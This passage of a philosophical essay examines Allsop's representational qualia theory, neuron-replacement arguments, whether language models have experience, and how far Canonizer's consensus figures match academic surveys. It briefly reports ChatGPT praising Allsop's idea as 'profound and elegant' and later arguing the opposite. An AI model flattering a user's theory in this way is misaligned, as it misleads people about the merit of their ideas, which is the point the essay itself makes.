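In *Quantum consciousness, quantum mysticism, and transhumanist engineering*, Papaioannou (2017) answered by imagining a scientist who tries three substitutes for glutamate. The first crosses the gap between neurons too slowly, and the second doesn't attach to the receptors well enough. The third crosses at the right speed and attaches just as glutamate does, so every neuron fires in the same sequence as before. Papaioannou asked what glutamate had been doing that the third substitute wasn't, and he wouldn't accept "redness" or "the binding system" as an answer.

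The best objection to Allsop's prediction is that if every neuron fires as before, including those that control speech, the person can't announce that redness has gone. The prediction requires glutamate to have some effect that the scientist missed. Russellian monism gives Allsop no reason to expect one, because on that view redness is the inner nature of something whose effects physics already describes.

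In *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, Resch (2022) argued that Allsop's position would require new physics. Allsop had said that the replacement argument assumes neurons do only what logic gates do. Resch replied that functionalists need to assume only that a computer with the right program could work out what a neuron would do next. He said that all known physical laws are computable, so if no device could stand in for a neuron, neurons must follow uncomputable laws. He thought Allsop had to choose between simple qualia with uncomputable physics and complex qualia with ordinary physics, and asked whether there was a third possibility.

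In 2025 Allsop suggested that redness might be a property of a quantum state and that entanglement, a quantum connection between particles, might do the binding. Quantum mechanics is computable, but a device that exchanged only ordinary electrical signals with its neighbours couldn't take part in the entanglement, so replacing a neuron with it could fail without any new laws of physics. In that case, Allsop's prediction about such devices would be right. It wouldn't show that binding is "more than cause and effect", as he also claims, because entanglement would be affecting how neurons fired, and engineers could try to build a replacement that reproduced the effect.

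As long as Allsop predicts that the person will notice a difference, a successful replacement would count against his theory. But he also wrote in July 2025 that a successful replacement would only "prove that there can be no qualia in the substituted system". Papaioannou responded with a passage from ChatGPT, which he said he agreed with. According to the passage, the theory becomes unfalsifiable if qualia can disappear without any change in what the person says or does.

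The charge is fair against this second position. The position also makes it harder to defend Allsop's claim that nobody can be wrong about their own qualia, because the person with the replaced brain would sincerely say that they still saw red. He could limit the claim to people who have qualia, but then someone's certainty that they have qualia wouldn't show that they do, since the person with the replaced brain would be just as certain.

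### Do language models have qualia?

In the same 2025 thread, Papaioannou suggested that ChatGPT has feelings, which led to a longer dispute. Allsop answered that the only relevant physical properties of a language model are the voltages inside the processor, which represent on or off, and that he couldn't imagine a voltage having a felt quality. He added that evolution or an engineer has to select qualities to represent information, and that nobody had done so for language models.

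Papaioannou said that one could dismiss people in the same way, as neurons that either fire or don't. Computers have complicated hardware underneath the ones and zeros, just as brains have complicated biochemistry underneath the firing. He asked how Allsop knew that language models didn't have qualia identical to parts of their hardware, if redness could be identical to glutamate. Allsop replied that the glutamate theory was only one of many possible theories, and that language models work purely by cause and effect, which can't produce direct apprehension.

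Gordon Swobe, another participant, gave a different reason for doubt. He said that feelings such as anger largely consist of sensing the state of one's body, and that a text-only model has no body to sense. Papaioannou pointed out that thinking of a dog feels different from thinking of the number five, even for someone with no emotional reaction to either. He saw no reason a model's internal patterns couldn't differ in a similar way.

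Allsop's appeal to what he can imagine is weak by his own standards. He says that nobody can learn what glutamate is like from a physical description of it, and that we need a dictionary before we can say which things have which qualities. The same must be true of voltages, so without the dictionary he can't rule out that they have qualities, and Papaioannou can't show that they do.

Allsop's better argument is that engineers design computers so that the physical form of a symbol doesn't matter. A program gives the same answer whether its ones are voltages or holes in paper, so even if voltages had qualities, the program wouldn't be using them to represent anything. This is a reason to doubt that we could learn about the qualities of a language model's hardware from its words. It doesn't show that the model has no experience, because functionalists think experience depends on the pattern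 of processing, which stays the same when the hardware changes.

ChatGPT supplied arguments to both men. Allsop had opened the thread with a response in which ChatGPT called his "quality problem" idea "a profound and elegant way of reframing the hard problem". In the passage Papaioannou posted five days later, ChatGPT said that Allsop was asserting his conclusion instead of proving it. The arguments in that passage are worth considering whoever wrote them, but ChatGPT's praise gives Allsop no independent support.

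## Is it the leading consensus among experts?

Allsop was already saying in an April 2012 talk that an expert consensus was emerging around his theory. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's summary of the talk, he thought the theory fitted surprisingly well with what Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, had taught about consciousness and spirit.

Three months later, in *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, his open letter to Dennett and Frankish, Allsop called Property Dualism the "leading expert consensus" and said that a newer camp, Representational Functionalism, lagged behind it. This and his earlier claim about a different camp could both be true, because a parent camp and a sub-camp can each lead at their own level. In the follow-up on PhilPapers, he said that two versions of property dualism, one functional and one material, were leading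 and that Representational Functionalism was growing fastest. He did not say how many supporters any of them had.

He did give numbers later. In May 2020, he wrote in *Qualia Blindness*, a thread on the Philosophy Now forum, that "the currently leading 40 or so experts" supported Representational Qualia Theory. The 63% in his 2023 paper was "more than 43" of the 69 participants, and he acknowledged that the sample was still small. In his reference list, he gives 10 January 2023 as the date he visited the camp's page, so the count is now almost four years old.

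The two totals are nearly the same size, but Allsop called the people in them experts in 2020 and participants in 2023, and the paper doesn't say how many of the participants were experts. If he was counting the same group both times, the camp gained only a few supporters in almost three years, and "experts" in 2020 meant everyone who had signed. He could use the word loosely. When a forum member called RCSaunders attacked the idea of settling questions by academic consensus, Allsop agreed and spoke of "theories supported by experts like you".

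Even the 2023 total is hard to reconstruct. Of 69 people, 43 would be 62% and 44 would be 64%, so either Allsop rounded the percentage for 44 down or the site counted some people as fractions.

### Lehar, Smythies and Hameroff

Allsop named four supporters in the 2020 thread: Dennett, Lehar, John Smythies and Stuart Hameroff. Someone can support a theory by signing a camp or by defending the same ideas in their own work, and outsiders can check the second more easily.

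Lehar's work supports Allsop on indirect realism and on people's certainty about how things appear to them. It doesn't support Allsop's main hope, which is that scientists will compare two people's qualia.

Smythies, a neuropsychiatrist, and Ramachandran had argued in print against direct realism. Smythies therefore agreed with Allsop about perception, but that doesn't show he thought consciousness consists of elemental qualities, since many people who reject direct realism don't think it does.

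Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, is known for the theory he developed with the physicist Roger Penrose that consciousness depends on quantum processes inside neurons. In the comments on *Consciousness*, a Conscious Entities blog post about a survey of the field, a reader listed several theories that the survey left out, including Penrose and Hameroff's. Allsop replied that theirs already had a camp on Canonizer and added, "I'm guessing that all of these theories would support" the Representational Qualia Theory camp. The existence of a camp for Hameroff's theory doesn't show that Hameroff signed on, and Allsop's guess about what the theory's supporters would accept is even weaker evidence.

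### How Dennett came to count as a supporter

Dennett is the most surprising name on the list, because Allsop had spent years attacking him. In *Consciousness and the Cartesian Theater* (1997), Allsop called Dennett's claim that people only seem to have qualia "absurd". In *Qualia* (March 2001), he said that Dennett was "completely wrong". He argued that even a mistaken seeming is conscious knowledge, and that such knowledge consists of qualia on what he already called "a representational qualia theory". Anyone who seems to have qualia would therefore have them.

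Dennett's best-known attack on the idea of qualia is his 1988 paper "Quining Qualia". "To quine" is a philosophers' joke meaning to deny resolutely that something real or significant exists or matters. Dennett wrote in the opening, "My goal is subversive" (quoted in Banno, *Nothing to do with Dennett's "Quining Qualia"*, 2020). Philosophers had often thought of qualia as intrinsic, ineffable, private, and known directly and infallibly. Dennett argued that nothing fits this description (SelfAwarePatterns, *The debate between phenomenal realism and illusionism*, 2022).

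Allsop doesn't think qualia are ineffable or private in principle either. But the rest of the description, that qualia are intrinsic and that people know them directly and infallibly, contains his theory's two main ideas.

Dennett rejected both ideas in a 1991 passage that Olivier5, a member of the Philosophy Forum, quotes. In his example, someone who sees red may say "Red!", step on the brake, judge that something is red or feel uneasy because red things upset them. Dennett thought that the brain's ability to tell colours apart, together with what it is then disposed to do, already explains all of this and leaves nothing for an extra quality to explain. He also denied that intuition reveals such a quality "directly", and called qualitative properties that are intrinsically conscious "a myth".

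Allsop's case for counting Dennett toward the consensus depends on a more moderate reading of Dennett's views. By July 2012, supporters of Representational Functionalism were proposing that Dennett meant that experiences have no "magical properties beyond the causal structure and dynamics of physics", not that subjective experience doesn't exist. Allsop asked Dennett in the open letter whether they were right. A sub-camp for Dennett's "Predictive Bayesian Coding Theory" followed his reply. Allsop described the theory as a significant update to Dennett's earlier account of consciousness. He reported that Dennett "admits there is something there" but thinks it best to ignore qualia, or to "quine" them.

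This reading has some merit. Dennett accepted that people see colour, and he offered an explanation of what happens when they do. If a quale is just whatever in the brain lets someone recognise red and react to it, he could accept that people have qualia. This is presumably the "light" sense of the word that Allsop had in mind.

But the light sense doesn't fit the camp's definition of consciousness as bound "elemental intrinsic qualities". The dispositions Dennett described concern what a brain state does, so they aren't intrinsic. He could accept the definition only if "intrinsic" also had a light sense, and then the definition would no longer express Allsop's theory. "Ignore" also understates Dennett's position, because he denied that qualia exist.

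The record of the exchange doesn't settle the matter in Allsop's favour. In the follow-up he wrote that Dennett "hasn't yet addressed the issue raised in the letter", so Dennett's reply seems not to have answered Allsop's question. In 2023 Allsop wrote that supporters of Dennett's camp had placed it under Representational Qualia Theory, and cited a personal communication from Dennett. Readers can't consult that communication, and it is unclear from Allsop's sentence whether Dennett approved the placement or only the account of his own theory.

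Dennett's published work suggests the opposite. Ball, Nagle and Votsis write in *Introduction to Mind and Brain* that, in an essay published after the 2012 exchange, he wanted to be "unequivocal in his repudiation of qualia". He thought that anything less might miss a chance for progress on consciousness. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, Dennett (2000) had also agreed with two neuroscientists that researchers were converging on a different theory, the global neuronal workspace, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems.

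Dennett died in April 2024, as Rao (2024) noted in *We Are All Dennettians Now*. If he did sign the camp and his name is still there, the site would treat his silence as consent to any new wording someone proposes.

### What the 63% measures

Allsop's exchange with RCSaunders shows how much disagreement the parent camp can contain. RCSaunders had written, "There really is no such thing as, 'qualia.'" Allsop asked whether he would support Dennett's camp or start a competing one, and pointed out that Dennett's was now a supporting sub-camp. If RCSaunders had joined Dennett's camp, he would have been counted as a supporter of the parent theory, which holds that consciousness consists of qualia, even though he thought qualia were a superstition.

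Allsop could reply that RCSaunders would also have had to accept the parent's statement. The site does ask for that, but a signer who takes "quale" in a loose sense may not notice any conflict. Even experts could make this mistake, given the "confusingly different" senses of the word that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions.

The 63% is therefore the share of participants who signed the camp or one beneath it. Allsop's paper doesn't divide that total among the sub-camps, so the figure doesn't show how many believe in intrinsic qualities. If ten of the 43 or 44 supporters had the light sense in mind, fewer than half of the 69 participants would hold the theory as Allsop means it.

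It is also unclear what the theory is ahead of. Most of its well-known rivals in the philosophy of mind, such as functionalism and property dualism, have camps beneath it and can't overtake it, because every signature they gain also counts for the theory. Allsop said in the Conscious Entities comments that Representational Qualia Theory itself sat beneath a camp called "Approachable Via Science". That camp must have at least as many supporters, so by the same rule the leading consensus is that science can study consciousness, and Allsop's theory leads only if that camp is left out.

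Allsop has a reason for stopping there, since experimenters can use the theory to decide what to look for. In the 2023 paper he compared the consensus camps to "a dynamic petition" that would eventually get experimenters' attention. That describes them better than "expert consensus" does, because a petition doesn't need a representative sample. The 43 signatures are evidence that some people want the research done, but they don't show what share of experts would refuse to sign.

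### Can an ordinary survey find agreement?

When Wallace questioned Canonizer's sampling and wording in 2018, Allsop defended his search for agreement by criticizing a PhilPapers survey. He said that Chalmers had heard of his project, had shared Wallace's concerns and had run that survey "the traditional way". Allsop called the result a "disaster" that falsely reinforced the belief that philosophers of mind had no consensus at all.

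Allsop has a point about fixed questions. In August 2025 he tried a questionnaire that Gordon Swobe had built with the help of language models to identify people's philosophy of mind. It classified him as a "reductive physicalist" with 27% certainty. In the thread *Philosophy of Mind Assessment app* (Swobe, 2025), Allsop said he could have answered almost every question differently depending on how he read the terms. Resch, who also tried it, often wanted to answer "it depends". Canonizer lets people write their own statement instead of choosing from someone else's list. But people who sign a statement written by others can also read its terms in different ways, and a signature doesn't record which reading they chose.

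The PhilPapers surveys have the advantage that Chalmers and David Bourget chose whom to ask before they knew the answers. In 2009 they invited 1,972 academic philosophers, and 931 took part. On perceptual experience, 31.5% accepted or leaned towards representationalism, 12.2% qualia theory, 11% disjunctivism (a form of direct realism) and 3.1% the sense-datum theory. The other 42% gave other answers, which could include being undecided. Qualia theory, which holds that experiences have intrinsic qualities beyond what they represent, is closest to Allsop's view. Even combined with the sense-datum theory, it drew only about 15%.

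This comparison is rough, because a philosopher who chose representationalism might still agree with some of what Allsop says. But it suggests that his central claim about qualities is a minority view among academic philosophers, even though the camp that makes the claim has a large majority on Canonizer.

In the 2020 survey, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited took part. Of those who answered its question on consciousness, about 33% favoured functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory (on which mental states are brain states), 7.5% panpsychism (on which consciousness is a basic feature of matter) and 4.5% eliminativism. Allsop might say that this list hides what the groups share. A parent camp for everyone except the eliminativists would cover about three quarters of these philosophers, but it would show agreement only if they accepted its statement. Many functionalists would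 reject a statement that called qualities elemental and intrinsic.

A traditional survey can show agreement if it includes a general question. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers also asked whether there is a hard problem of consciousness. About 62% of those who answered said yes and 30% said no, so philosophers who disagreed about the solution could still agree that there was a problem. Allsop is in the minority. He wrote under the Conscious Entities post, "I always similarly claim there is no 'hard problem'."

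Other surveys have asked people closer to the science. The Conscious Entities post discusses one by Matthias Michel and colleagues, which 249 people completed. Global workspace theory was the most popular, though fewer than a third of them supported it. Integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects, also did well. The survey offered only a short list of scientific theories because, as Michel explained in the comments, more options would have made it messier and slower to fill in. He agreed that there should perhaps have been more options for sceptics. Someone with Allsop's view would also have had trouble finding it on the list, a limitation that applied equally to everyone who answered.

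In an older study, *Beliefs About Consciousness and Reality of Participants at 'Tucson II'*, Barušs and Moore (1998) surveyed people at a scientific meeting with a questionnaire they had developed to measure fundamental beliefs about consciousness. People who attend such meetings are self-selected, as Canonizer's signers are. But the researchers could identify the group they had approached, and nobody rewrote the questions to bring the answers closer together.

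### The experts in debate

Allsop's case would be stronger if leading theorists shared his theory's basic claims. In 2022, advocates of four theories compared their views at a meeting held by the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Anil Seth, an advocate of a fifth, added his contribution to the published account afterwards. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Boly and colleagues concluded that there was "more controversy than agreement" between the theories, even about what consciousness is and how to tell when someone is conscious.

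This was a debate between a few advocates, so it can't show how many researchers hold each view, and disagreement was to be expected because the organiser invited rivals. The positions are still informative. Advocates of the global workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories all listed functionalism as their metaphysical commitment. Stanislas Dehaene, who spoke for the global workspace, thinks engineers could in principle build the architecture of conscious processing into a machine. Allsop denies that a machine working only by cause and effect could be conscious.

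Integrated information theory comes closer to Allsop. Its advocates start from the existence of experience, which they call immediate and irrefutable, and say every experience is intrinsic and unitary. But they also say every experience is structured, and they use that structure to explain how colours feel, whereas Allsop starts with simple qualities and binds them together. Many researchers reject integrated information theory outright. In 2023 a group of scientists and philosophers, including Dennett and Frankish, signed a public letter against it. Daily Nous reported the dispute in *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023).

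Allsop's remaining defence is that changes in the count matter more than any single count. He told Wallace that an argument's quality can be measured by how many people it converts, and he expects experiments to persuade people to leave the mistaken camps. Following the same people over time could reveal something that a one-off survey misses. But with 69 participants, four people changing their minds would move the result by almost six percentage points, and a few newcomers recruited by Allsop could move it as much.

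Experiments may not change people's minds as he expects, either. Mudrik and colleagues cite a study which found that one can predict which theory an experiment will support from its methods, whatever the results. If researchers keep choosing methods that favour their own theories, each camp could keep gathering supporting evidence without anyone having to change their mind.
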